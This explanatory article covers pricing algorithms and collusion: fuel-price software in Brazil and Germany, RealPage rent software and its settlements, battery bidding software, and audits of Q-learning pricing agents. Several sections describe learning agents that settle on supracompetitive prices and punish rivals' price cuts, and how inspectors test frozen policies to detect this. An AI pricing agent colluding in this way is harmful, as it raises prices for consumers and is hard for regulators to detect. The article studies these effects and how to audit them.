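The estimates could also be too low because of the comparison group. The other stations in the municipality compete with Aprix's clients, so they may raise their prices when the clients do, and the difference between the two groups would miss the increase they share. And if software affects margins mainly where every local station adopts it, as in Germany, comparing clients with non-clients in the same municipality is a poor way to find the effect.

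In April 2026, CADE approved a settlement in which Intelprice acknowledged its involvement in the conduct under investigation. The company must keep its clients' prices and strategies separate, particularly when they compete in the same market, and explain its pricing model to CADE. It must also notify CADE if its market share in a municipality reaches 20%, and it cannot sign new contracts until the measures are in place. According to Oliveira Neto, Intelprice also agreed to pay about R$70,800 (US$13,600) and not to require clients to follow its recommendations, but it did not have to redesign the algorithm.

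CADE is still investigating, and the proceedings against Intelprice are suspended until CADE's tribunal makes a final ruling. There has been no ruling so far that stations colluded through Aprix, and any such ruling would concern shared software rather than separate learning agents.

### How Australian retailers coordinated without algorithms

People can also coordinate fuel prices without talking to each other. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) describes how the dominant retailers in Perth used price leadership and price experiments to move the market to a more profitable pricing pattern over about three years. Assad and colleagues' draft cites it among papers that found margin increases similar in size to the German ones.

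*How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, published by UNSW BusinessThink, describes Byrne's later study of Melbourne. Six large retailers there subscribed to Informed Sources, a private service that showed them each other's prices at every station in near real time, but employees set the prices. Between 2007 and 2013, the retailers' average margin, weighted by sales volume, rose by about 30%.

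At first, all the retailers raised their prices every Wednesday and then let them fall during the week. Coles and BP raised theirs first. Woolworths waited a few hours and won customers while it was still cheaper. These extra sales were an unspoken reward for going along with the increase.

Woolworths kept trying to wait longer. When the delay grew too long, the leading retailers let the cycle collapse, and once they priced below wholesale cost for four straight weeks. Byrne thinks they meant the low prices both to punish Woolworths and to signal that they would not accept a longer delay. About 18 months of instability followed, during which the day of the price rise moved from Wednesday through the rest of the week.

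The retailers eventually settled on a different pattern, in which the leader raised prices at a few of its stations, waited for the others to match, and then raised prices at its other stations over several days. They took about five years to reach a stable arrangement. By comparison, explicit petrol cartels in Australia in the 1990s needed 40 to 45 phone calls to coordinate, and one in Quebec made up to 65 in a day.

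Melbourne's retailers raised margins about as much as in Germany, using detailed price data but no pricing algorithms. High margins alone are therefore weaker evidence that algorithms have colluded. But price data alone cannot explain the German increase, because stations with and without the software had access to the same public database.

Australia's competition authority sued Informed Sources and settled in December 2015, and Coles left the service as part of the deal. Perth had limited stations to one price change a day, hoping to make prices easier for drivers to compare. Byrne says that retailers there reached a new pattern much faster and more smoothly than in Melbourne, because they could no longer bargain over a few hours' delay.

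Slower price changes may not have helped German drivers either. Since 1 April 2026, a rule has allowed stations to raise prices only once a day. Researchers at the economic research institutes ZEW Mannheim and DICE found that petrol margins then rose by about six cents a litre. They compared only the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after, so the increase may not last.

### Faster prices and simple rules online

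Pricing programs can raise prices without learning. Normann and colleagues cite Musolff's 2024 study of Amazon sellers as evidence that adopting pricing software can lead to higher prices. Many of these sellers use simple rules, such as charging slightly less than the cheapest rival. Two programs with this rule drive each other's prices down, but some sellers add a second rule that regularly resets their price to a high level. If one seller goes from $6 back to $10, a rival programmed to stay one cent cheaper raises its price to $9.99. Musolff found that such resets induce competitors to raise their prices.

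Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), studied hourly prices for over-the-counter medicines at five large online retailers. Some retailers could change their prices much more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, these abilities are enough to make prices higher than if all sellers set them at the same time, even though no seller colludes in the usual sense. A faster seller is in effect committed to reacting, and a slower one sets its price with this in mind.

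Baek and colleagues' market illustrates this. Sellers have no costs, and one that charges p while its rival charges r sells 1 − p + 0.5r units. If both choose at the same time, each charges the competitive price of 0.667. If the slower seller first sets a price of p, the faster seller's most profitable response is 0.5 + 0.25p, so it raises its own price by a quarter of any increase the slower seller makes. The slower seller therefore loses fewer customers by charging more than it would if its rival's price stayed fixed. It earns p × (1.25 − 0.875p), which is highest at a price of 0.714.

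| What the faster seller does | Slower seller's price | Faster seller's price | Slower seller's profit | Faster seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at the same time as its rival | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Responds with its most profitable price | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Always matches its rival's price | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the second row, both prices are higher and both sellers earn more, especially the faster one. This agrees with Brown and MacKay's simulation based on the retailers' prices, in which pricing algorithms increased markups, most of all for the retailers with the fastest technology.

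In the third row, the faster seller is committed to matching any price, so the slower seller gains nothing by undercutting and charges the monopoly price. The faster seller could earn more in that period by charging 0.75, but its program matches the monopoly price instead. A person could write this rule in one line of code, and a station following it would respond to price cuts immediately, as the German adopters did. But the station would also match price increases, and the German adopters became no more likely to respond to those.

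Faster responses by one seller should raise prices a little even if the rival has no software, but Assad and colleagues found no increase where only some stations adopted it. The two findings may still be compatible, because in the second row the slower seller's profit rises by only 0.4% and the faster seller's by 3.6%, and effects that small would be easy to miss in real data.

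## What did shared rent-pricing software do, and how did the court cases end?

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords who compete with one another. Tenants began suing the company and its clients in October 2022, after an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. Their amended complaint, published in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes the software in detail, but it gives only the plaintiffs' account, which was never tested at trial.

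### How the software arrived at a rent

RealPage offered three products. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), share much of their code and use clients' private data. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in 2017, relies mainly on competitor information that landlords enter themselves.

Clients of AIRM and YieldStar agreed to share data on every apartment, updated nightly. The data included the rent after discounts, the lease length, and the number of people who had visited or applied. Listing websites show asking rents, but not what tenants agreed to pay or what landlords charged for renewals. RealPage also collected data through its other products, which gave it information on more than 16 million units, although AIRM and YieldStar priced only about 3 million. Its staff made over 50,000 calls a month to ask landlords about rents and occupancy.

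The Justice Department describes the pricing process in AIRM roughly as follows:

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage retrains its models of supply and demand on millions of leases and applications from many landlords. It uses the resulting parameters for all AIRM clients nationwide.
2. For each property, the software picks similar buildings nearby and works out the lowest and highest market rents from their signed leases. It never recommends a rent below the minimum, but it can go above the maximum.
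3. Every night it forecasts vacancies and applications. If leasing is ahead of the forecast or behind it, the software recommends a new rent.
4. To decide how far the rent should move, it estimates how many leases the property would gain or lose at each price, using data from the property and its competitors.
5. Once the manager has entered a rent for a floor plan, the software adjusts it for each apartment, allowing for things like the view and the date the lease would end.

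The last step includes a feature that prevents too many leases from ending at once. If many apartments would become vacant in twelve months, the software sets a higher rent for a twelve-month lease than for an eleven- or thirteen-month lease. When too few leases end in a given month, it never lowers rents to compensate. Under a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, the software also counted competitors' expiring leases. Even a landlord who overrode every recommendation could therefore charge rents that reflected competitors' private data.

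RealPage, by contrast, calls a property's own supply and demand "much more important than a competitor's rents" in a company FAQ quoted in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026). In a longer excerpt in Calder-Wang and Kim's slides, the company says that the property's own data determine whether a rent should change, and that pooled, anonymised data help determine by how much. But the Justice Department alleges that the software also recommended increases for properties whose supply and demand were in balance, simply because competitors' rents had risen.

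### How landlords accepted or overrode it

Each morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. Managers could accept many recommendations at once, but they had to justify each rejection in writing. A RealPage pricing adviser reviewed the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's supervisor.

Landlords could also let the software apply its recommendations automatically within set limits. The default limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, so a rent of $2,000 could rise to $2,060 in a day or $2,160 in a week without anyone approving it. Landlords could change these limits or turn the feature off, but RealPage trained its advisers to persuade landlords to widen them.

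RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023, far below the 80% to 90% in earlier press reports. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. The Justice Department sees these wider ranges as evidence of influence, but a landlord who kept the previous day's rent would often be within 5% too, since that allows a difference of $100 in either direction on a $2,000 recommendation.

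RealPage trained one set of models on data from many landlords and used it to advise all of them, whereas Calvano and colleagues' agents each learned from their own profits. AIRM uses machine learning to predict demand, so its clients' rents could rise together without any program having learned by trial and error to collude or to punish a rent cut.

Landlords also allegedly coordinated by contacting each other directly, without software. According to the complaint, a director at the landlord Camden asked a competitor, LivCor, in September 2020 how its renewal increases were going, and Camden then raised its own cap on renewal increases to match LivCor's gains.

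### Did the software raise rents?

Better pricing software can raise rents when demand is strong, even without coordination, so higher rents among RealPage's clients would not show that the software coordinated their pricing. Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate the two effects. They recorded by hand which management companies had adopted which software, then combined that record with annual rents and occupancy rates for large apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, their data covered 37,216 buildings, about a quarter of which used pricing software.

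They call the first effect responsive pricing, meaning that the software adjusts rents to demand faster than a person would. The second is coordinated pricing, where it sets rents to maximise its clients' joint profit. The two effects should leave different patterns in the data:

| Comparison | Responsive pricing in a recession | Responsive pricing in a boom | Coordinated pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
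| Adopters compared with others in the same market | Lower rents, higher occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy |
| Adopters where more buildings use the software | Lower rents, lower occupancy | Higher rents, higher occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy |

Calder-Wang and Kim found clear evidence of responsive pricing. During the recession, between 2008 and 2010, buildings that had adopted the software charged less than similar buildings nearby and filled more apartments. During the recovery they charged more and had more vacancies. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to "lower rents" and "less vacancies". The findings give this claim some support, but only for the recession.

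They also found signs of coordination. In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Responsive pricing alone cannot explain this, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could, so the researchers tested directly which goal the rents fitted better.

The test depends on how easily tenants move. In ten cities, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that a typical building loses 3.26% of its tenants if it alone raises rent by 1%, but that if all the apartment buildings in their data do so, together they lose only 1.30%, because most of the tenants who would have moved to another of these buildings stay. A program that maximises each landlord's own profit should use the first figure, while one that maximises joint profit would put more weight on the second and recommend higher rents. The researchers could not see which figure RealPage's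 software used, though someone who could read the program might be able to tell.

The researchers therefore worked backwards from the rents. For each possible goal, individual or joint profit, they calculated the markup it implied and subtracted that from the rent to estimate the landlord's costs. If landlords were pursuing that goal, the estimated costs should be unrelated to factors that affect only demand and markups, such as how many similar apartments compete with the building. From 2009 to 2017, joint profit fitted the data significantly better than individual profit among users of RealPage's original software, and also among users of LRO, which another company then owned. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups.

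If separate programs had learned to collude with each other, users of the two products should have coordinated too. The rent data show no sign that they did.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised markups by $24.90 per apartment per month in 2019, about 1.7% of the average rent in the ten cities. The estimate would have been $53.10 if RealPage had fully combined its original software with LRO, but they found no evidence that it had done so by 2019. Across the 4.2 million apartments priced with the software, the lower estimate comes to about $105 million a month. The paper gives the annual total as $1.5 billion, but twelve months at that rate is $1.26 billion.

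The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. Its estimates were much higher, at an average of $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, as summarised in NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Neither estimate includes what tenants may have saved when the software lowered rents in a weak market.

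The smaller estimate may even reflect full coordination. According to a PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, a nearly full building cannot take in many of the tenants who leave a more expensive rival. Landlords then have less to gain from coordinating.

Calder-Wang and Kim call their result "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". Their test shows only which of two simplified models fits better. A third possibility is that sharing information changed rents without coordination, because landlords who know more about demand would price differently even if each pursued only its own profit. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a way to tell whether rents were higher than shared information alone could explain.

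### Batteries that held back power

Australia's electricity market records every bid, so a study there could test shared software more directly. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies large batteries that store power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Their owners set general goals, and software from an outside provider submits the bids. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, together run two thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known.

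Eschenbaum looked for moments when a battery had held back power by asking more than the market price. He recalculated the market as if the battery had offered that power at the going price. Suppose its owner would have earned another $100, but the lower market price would have cost the owners of other batteries $150. Software that maximizes only its client's profit would sell the power, while software that gives the other owners' profits equal weight would hold it back.

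The estimated weight on the profits of the provider's other clients was close to one, the value for full coordination. This effect appeared only in the evening peak, and only when the provider controlled about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market level. Below 30% there was no effect, and above 70% a single owner usually dominated, which left too little data for the test.

A battery may also hold back power to sell it later at a better price, so Eschenbaum had to estimate the value of the stored energy. An error in that estimate could look like coordination. To check for this, he replaced the provider's other clients with matched groups of batteries that used different software. None of 500 such groups explained the bids as well as the real one. This is good evidence that the behaviour follows the software, though it doesn't show whether the providers intended it or how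 the programs came to behave that way. The cost to consumers was small, about $5.5 million a year.

### Why would a vendor want higher prices?

Harrington shows that a vendor designs a pricing program differently from a seller that writes one for its own use, because the vendor wants to profit from selling the program. The most the vendor can charge is how much more a firm earns with the program than it would without it, so the vendor designs the program to make that amount as large as possible.

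A vendor does not make its software more attractive to buy by raising its clients' average price, because a firm that refuses the software also benefits by undercutting them. Harrington proves that if firms decide independently whether to buy the software, the average price stays at the competitive level however many buy it.

The vendor can still gain by making prices respond more strongly to demand. It knows that copies of its program will compete with each other, so it can have them all charge more when demand is strong. A version of Baek and colleagues' market shows the effect. Sellers have no costs, and one that charges p while the others charge r on average sells a − p + 0.5r units. Let a be 0.8 in weak periods and 1.2 in strong ones, with each equally likely. Harrington's formulas then give these prices when all sellers use the software in question:

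| Who designs the pricing | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software, one fixed price | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Each seller designs its own program | 0.533 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| A vendor, whose clients decide independently | 0.467 | 0.867 | 0.667 |
| A vendor, whose clients agree to adopt together | 0.800 | 1.200 | 1.000 |

An outside vendor can therefore raise prices without any agreement among its customers, but in this model it does so only when demand is strong. Buyers lose slightly because they buy more in the periods when prices are higher. They pay an average of 0.697 per unit under the vendor's program, compared with 0.693 when each seller designs its own.

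If the firms agree that all will adopt the software or none will, no firm can refuse it and undercut the rest. The vendor then does best by maximising its clients' joint profit, and the average price rises to 1, the monopoly price. If only half the firms join such an agreement, they charge 0.78 on average and the others charge 0.68.

Harrington proposes using this difference as a test. If average prices rise with the number of adopters, that would be evidence that the firms coordinated their decisions to adopt. Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents are higher where more buildings use the same software, which fits this pattern, but the same doubt about costs applies.

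The result depends on Harrington's model, which assumes many small sellers who cannot influence one another's decisions. His 2022 version had only two firms, and an adopter committed to its pricing rule before its rival set a price. He reports that the vendor's program has the same key properties in both versions if demand varies enough. He also discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotel software retained him after he began the study.

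### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, because landlords who charge high rents independently do not violate the law, even if each expects the others to do the same.

Every RealPage client had an agreement with RealPage, but a licence between a vendor and a customer is not a price-fixing agreement between competitors. Plaintiffs can try to connect the licences through a "hub-and-spoke" theory, in which the vendor is the hub and each licence is a spoke. They must also show a rim, meaning an understanding among the competitors.

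The classic example is *Interstate Circuit v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1939. The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to make rival cinemas charge a minimum ticket price for later showings. Each distributor knew that the others had received the request and that complying alone would be risky. They complied, and the court inferred an agreement.

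That reasoning is harder to apply to pricing software. Courts look for "plus factors", which are circumstantial evidence that similar behaviour results from an agreement. One of the strongest is conduct that would hurt a firm if its rivals did not join in. But software that tracks demand well can be worth buying whatever rivals do, as Harrington points out. He thinks the case would be much clearer if a vendor would sell its program only if enough competitors also bought it.

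In the renters' case against RealPage, the judge in Nashville refused in December 2023 to dismiss the main claims. He gave particular weight to landlords having handed over their private data knowing that RealPage would collect the same data from their competitors and use it to recommend rents. But he did not treat the arrangement as automatically illegal, which is how courts treat ordinary price fixing, so the renters would have had to prove that it harmed competition on balance.

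The Justice Department's approach relied less on an agreement among the landlords themselves. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the later settlement, describes two kinds of unlawful agreement, one to share sensitive data and the other to use RealPage's software to align rents. Landlords made the second kind individually with RealPage, and the department argued that together these agreements harmed competition. McQuade (2025) argues in a law-review note that current antitrust law does not adequately address the scheme and that legislators need to act.

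Similar claims about hotel prices failed in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, in which guests sued hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip and the supplier of their pricing software. The software came from Rainmaker, which also sold LRO to RealPage. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding no plausible claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, that they had to accept the recommended prices, or that the software pooled their confidential data.

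On appeal, the guests dropped the hub-and-spoke claim and argued that the hotels' separate software licences, taken together, restrained competition. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in August 2025. It held that a licence does not restrain trade in hotel rooms merely because it helps a hotel set its prices, even if several competitors buy the same software. The decision did not bind the courts hearing the RealPage cases in Tennessee and North Carolina, where the plaintiffs also had a stronger argument because RealPage's clients had pooled private data.

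### What the federal settlement changed

RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The Department of Justice sets out the main terms in its impact statement:

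| | What the government alleged | What the settlement allows |
|---|---|---|
| Data for recommending a rent | Competitors' private data, updated nightly | The owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Private data for training the models | Leases and applications from many landlords | Only data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Surveys of landlords | Over 50,000 calls a month | None |
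| Automatic acceptance | Default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | Only within limits that each landlord sets individually |
| Limits on rent changes | Rules that tended to push rents up | The same limit in both directions, set by each landlord |

As an exception, if a property has less than two years of its own data and its owner has no comparable property, RealPage may use data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may not train its three existing models to distinguish areas smaller than a state. Future models trained on sensitive private data may not be trained to distinguish any areas within the country. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months.

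RealPage can therefore still recommend rents to competing landlords. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust advocacy group, told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The government told the court that the settlement fully resolves its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

Some evidence supports Hepner's view. Eschenbaum found that Australian batteries with the same provider bid more alike after a July 2025 reform made more data on the batteries public. A shared program may therefore still move its clients' prices together without private data. Using only a landlord's own data also has risks, since sellers who ignored their rivals' prices in Baek and colleagues' simulations often charged too much. The rules on automatic acceptance and rent limits may matter as much as the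 data rules, because they reduce the vendor's direct influence over rents.

In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) concludes that restricting data sharing may not prevent independent learning agents from colluding and could even weaken competition. Ye gave two Q-learning agents perfect information about current demand from a common source. The two agents still learned to collude and punish price cuts, but earned less than agents without the information. This result has little bearing on RealPage because Ye's third party supplied information about demand and left each agent to find its own prices.

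### The landlords' settlements

The Justice Department settled separately with Greystar, the largest apartment manager in the United States, and a judge approved the settlement in March 2026. Greystar also agreed to pay $7 million to nine states, Courthouse News reported. LivCor also settled with nine states for $7 million, and a judge entered the final judgment in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

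WSOC-TV in Charlotte reported that RealPage's federal settlement did not cover North Carolina's own case. The District of Columbia had separately sued RealPage and more than a dozen landlords in November 2023. One of the landlords, William C. Smith & Co., settled in 2025 for $1.05 million.

The largest sum came from the renters' class action in Nashville, where the settlements total $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The class includes people who rented apartments between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 in properties licensed to use RealPage's pricing software. They have until 29 January 2027 to submit a claim. The settling defendants are landlords and property managers, not RealPage, and they also agreed to change their business practices.

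The court approved the settlements in October 2026 and dismissed the case against the settling defendants (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Those defendants denied all wrongdoing, and the claims against them ended without a ruling on liability. The fund equals about three and a half months of the extra rent in Calder-Wang and Kim's lower estimate, which covers all users of the software. But the class period lasted just over seven years.

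## What does inspecting each agent's policy reveal, and what does it miss?

The Q-learning agents in these simulations are about as easy to inspect as a pricing program can be. Once an agent stops learning, its policy is a table with one price for each of 225 situations. An inspector can look up what the agent would do in any of them, including those that never arise. (A neural network has no such table, so inspecting one takes indirect tools such as probes, small classifiers that read a property from the network's internal activity.)

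Even so, Calvano and colleagues had trouble describing what their agents had learned. The tables varied so much between sessions that averaging them would give an almost flat policy, like that of a seller who charges a fairly competitive price whatever happened last period. Averaging only the sessions that ended at the same prices helped little, since the resulting policy had a high price at the point where the agents had settled, lower prices elsewhere, and no other recognisable pattern. They suggested studying the combined behaviour of two agents that had trained together instead.

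### Two rules for two prices

A market with only two prices, high and low, shows why pairs matter. Suppose that each seller earns 10 when both charge the high price and 6 when both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 12 and the other earns 3. Consider two possible policies:

- **Rule A:** charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise.
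- **Rule B:** charge whatever the rival charged last period.

The table gives the next pair of prices, with seller 1's price first. In the last column, seller 1 uses Rule A and seller 2 uses Rule B.

| Last prices | A with A | B with B | A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High, high | High, high | High, high |
| High, low | Low, low | Low, high | Low, high |
| Low, high | Low, low | High, low | Low, low |
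| Low, low | High, high | Low, low | High, low |

Two sellers with Rule A reach the high price from every start. Two sellers with Rule B stay at their first price, high or low, if both start at the same one. If their first prices differ, they swap prices every period. A seller with Rule A and one with Rule B stay at the high price if they both start there. From any other start, they cycle through the other three situations, and each seller averages (6 + 3 + 12) / 3 = 7.

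An inspector who sees only Rule A cannot tell whether its owner will earn 10 or 7, a profit gain of 1 or 0.25. Rules A and B both set a low price after an undercut, so an inspector could fairly describe either as a punishment rule. But after one accidental price cut, two sellers using Rule A return to the high price after a single period of low prices, while a seller using Rule A and a seller using Rule B never return to it.

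In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learning agents in a simplified market learned Rule A, which game theorists call "win-stay, lose-shift". The algorithm that Normann and colleagues gave their participants followed nearly the same rule.

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined all 256 pairs of the 16 possible policies in a market with two prices, the competitive and monopoly prices of the standard duopoly. Only three pairs can be equilibria in every situation: both sellers always charge the low price, both use Rule A, or both charge the high price until someone cuts it and the low price from then on. Of 1,000 simulated pairs of Q-learners, 41% ended with both using Rule A, 2.4% with both using the rule that never returns to the high price after a cut, and 3.6% with both always charging the low price. The other 53% did not end in an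 equilibrium.

Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so at least 40% of those high-price periods came from pairs that were not in a collusive equilibrium. Collusive equilibrium is a demanding standard, because each seller must respond optimally even in situations the pair never reaches. Two sellers with Rule B would fail it, although neither could gain by undercutting the other when both charge the high price, provided it gave enough weight to later profits.

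With 15 prices, the number of possible pairs of policies has 530 digits, so nobody can list them all. Inspectors have to test particular policies, and what they can learn depends on how much they have access to.

### One policy

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published a large audit of this kind in November 2026. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the standard duopoly, switched learning off and tested the frozen policies. One test used only a single agent's table. At each agent's usual price, they read from the table how its next price depended on its rival's last price. They compared this reaction function with the price that would earn the most in a single round, which rises steadily with the rival's price.

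The two were only weakly related, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.18 across the 2,048 agents and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. The rest of each table looked like random speckle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishment rules by hand into a table of the same size. These appeared as clean bands, so the format could have represented a tidy punishment rule if the agents had learned one.

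But the low correlation is weak evidence against punishment. Suppose an agent charged its usual price only if its rival charged that price last period, and one fixed low price otherwise. It would punish every price cut, but its correlation would be only about 0.12 if its usual price were the tenth of the 15 prices.

An inspector can reliably tell from a single policy which data the program uses, whether it stores rivals' past prices, and whether someone has built in a rule such as matching a rival or resetting to a high price. If the program stores no past prices, the inspector can rule out that it punishes rivals for earlier price cuts.

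A program that ignores its rivals' prices can still learn to charge high prices, so ignoring them isn't enough to clear it of collusion. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, gave Q-learners a memory of only their own last price. In a market with five possible prices and closer competition than in the standard duopoly, they still ended nearer to the monopoly price than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one agent to cut its price, its rival carried on as before. The first agent then lowered its price further before returning to the high price, and lost money in the process.

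In effect, the agent punishes itself for cutting its price. It could avoid the loss by behaving differently after a cut, but to learn this during training it would have to depart from its policy in two consecutive periods. If it explores in 1% of periods, that happens about once in 10,000 periods. The behaviour fits Harrington's definition of a reward-punishment scheme, but calling it collusion is odd when neither seller responds to the other.

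Courthoud presents the result as a warning about Harrington's proposal to prohibit programs that base their prices on a rival's past prices. Harrington meant the proposal only for this simple setting, not as a rule for real markets. The effect also depends on how the experiment is set up. Deng and colleagues' tabular agents ended near the competitive price when they remembered only their own last one or two prices.

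### One policy and some scripted opponents

An inspector with a simulator can also test an agent against opponents whose rules are known. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used an opponent that charges a high price until a rival undercuts it, then permanently switches to the competitive price. They started each match at the high price, so the agent had a cooperative arrangement to lose. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77%) undercut the opponent and triggered the punishment.

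They take this as a sign that the agents have no working model of their opponent. The result may be partly due to the new partner being unfamiliar. The agents had learned to respond to one partner's prices, and many of their responses to other prices are low. Such an agent will undercut a new partner however that partner would react, even if it has learned not to undercut its old one.

The agents also did badly against an easy opponent, a seller that always charges the monopoly price. The best reply to that seller is a price of about 1.662, but the agents' average collusion index in these matches was 0.22, which corresponds to a price of about 1.57. They undercut the seller by more than the most profitable amount, and they never corrected this because they were no longer learning.

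The policies' average collusion index was 0.155 against nine scripted opponents and 0.67 against their training partners. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a close replica of the industry. If the replica used a standard set of opponents instead of the rivals' actual programs, most of these agents would look close to competitive.

### Both policies

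With both tables, an inspector can work out where prices will go from any starting pair, because each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. Calvano and colleagues drew this as a graph, with a point for each of the 225 pairs and an arrow to the pair that follows.

In the example session, every situation leads to the same long-run prices, in six steps on average and 18 at most. Both sellers' prices first move towards low levels and then climb, whether one or both sellers have moved away from the long-run prices. In 92% of all sessions, the agents returned to their long-run prices from every situation.

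The set of starting situations that lead to the same long-run prices is their basin of attraction. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found much the same pattern as Calvano and colleagues. In 914 of their 1,024 pairs (89%), a single basin covered all 225 situations. Calvano and colleagues took the return to high prices as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after a punishment. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that if every situation leads to the same long-run prices, prices will return to that level after any disturbance, so the return alone cannot be evidence of punishment.

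Prices would sometimes return after a forced cut even without training. There are only 225 situations, so the prices set by two fixed tables must eventually repeat. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled tables with random values, prices still returned to where they had been after 70% of forced cuts, compared with 99% for trained pairs. Trained pairs also returned faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14, and more often to high prices.

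This is a good reason not to rely on the return, but a single basin does not rule out punishment either. Two sellers with Rule A also reach the high price from every start, yet Rule A deters price cuts. A cut earns 12 and then 6, for a total of 18, while two periods at the high price earn 20. An inspector would have to look at what happens between the cut and the return to the high price.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, forced price increases as well as cuts, and both led to price wars. In the audit, too, when one seller raised its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its own in 960 of 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. Prices then recovered as they do after an undercut.

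A rule that punishes any departure from the usual prices, even an increase, can still make undercutting unprofitable, and Epivent and Lambin accept that such a rule can be part of an equilibrium. They also found agents that settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from those. The same kind of response can therefore hold prices down as well as up, which suggests that it keeps a pair of agents at whatever prices they have settled on.

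A forced price cut can also give a misleading result. *Artificial Collusion* contains a two-price example in which both sellers charge the low price only after seller 1 has undercut seller 2. Both start at the high price, and an experimenter makes seller 1 cut. With the profits used above, seller 1 earns 12, then both sellers charge the low price and earn 6, and then they return to the high price. Because the cut lost money and prices recovered, the result looks like collusion backed by punishment.

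But seller 1 never reacts when seller 2 undercuts it, so seller 2 could earn 12 in every period instead of 10. The high price lasts only because seller 2 has not learned this. Forcing seller 2 to cut its price would have revealed the problem, but with 15 prices and cuts that can last any number of periods, there are too many possible deviations to test one by one.

### Could either seller have earned more?

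Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked all departures at once. They froze one agent's policy and calculated the other's exact best response, meaning its best price in each of the 225 situations, given how the frozen agent would react in every later period.

In a repeat of the original test, a seller made the most profitable one-period price cut and then went back to its own policy. This lost money in 946 of 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the seller gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards. However, switching to a best response to the rival's policy raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

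The two results are compatible because the seller follows a different plan in each. In the first test, the seller returns to its learned policy after a forced cut and usually charges low prices for several periods. The second calculation lets the seller choose every later price as well, so if it knows how its rival will recover, it can take advantage of the recovery.

The 17.5% is harder to reconcile with the equilibrium checks of Calvano and colleagues, who found an average loss of only 0.2% and concluded that even a very smart opponent would have little room to exploit their agents.

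Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think Calvano and colleagues tested only whether an agent could gain by changing one price and then following its own policy. The original description gives this reading some support, because it calculates the value of a price with linear equations, which works only if the agent's later choices are already fixed. However, Calvano and colleagues do call the result a best response.

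If this reading is right, both figures can be correct. Calvano and colleagues' agents did worse away from their usual prices, and their average loss over all situations was 1.8%. A plan that passes through many of those situations could gain that much repeatedly. At a discount factor of 0.95, a constant profit earned forever is worth 20 times one period's profit, so such gains could add up to 10% or more.

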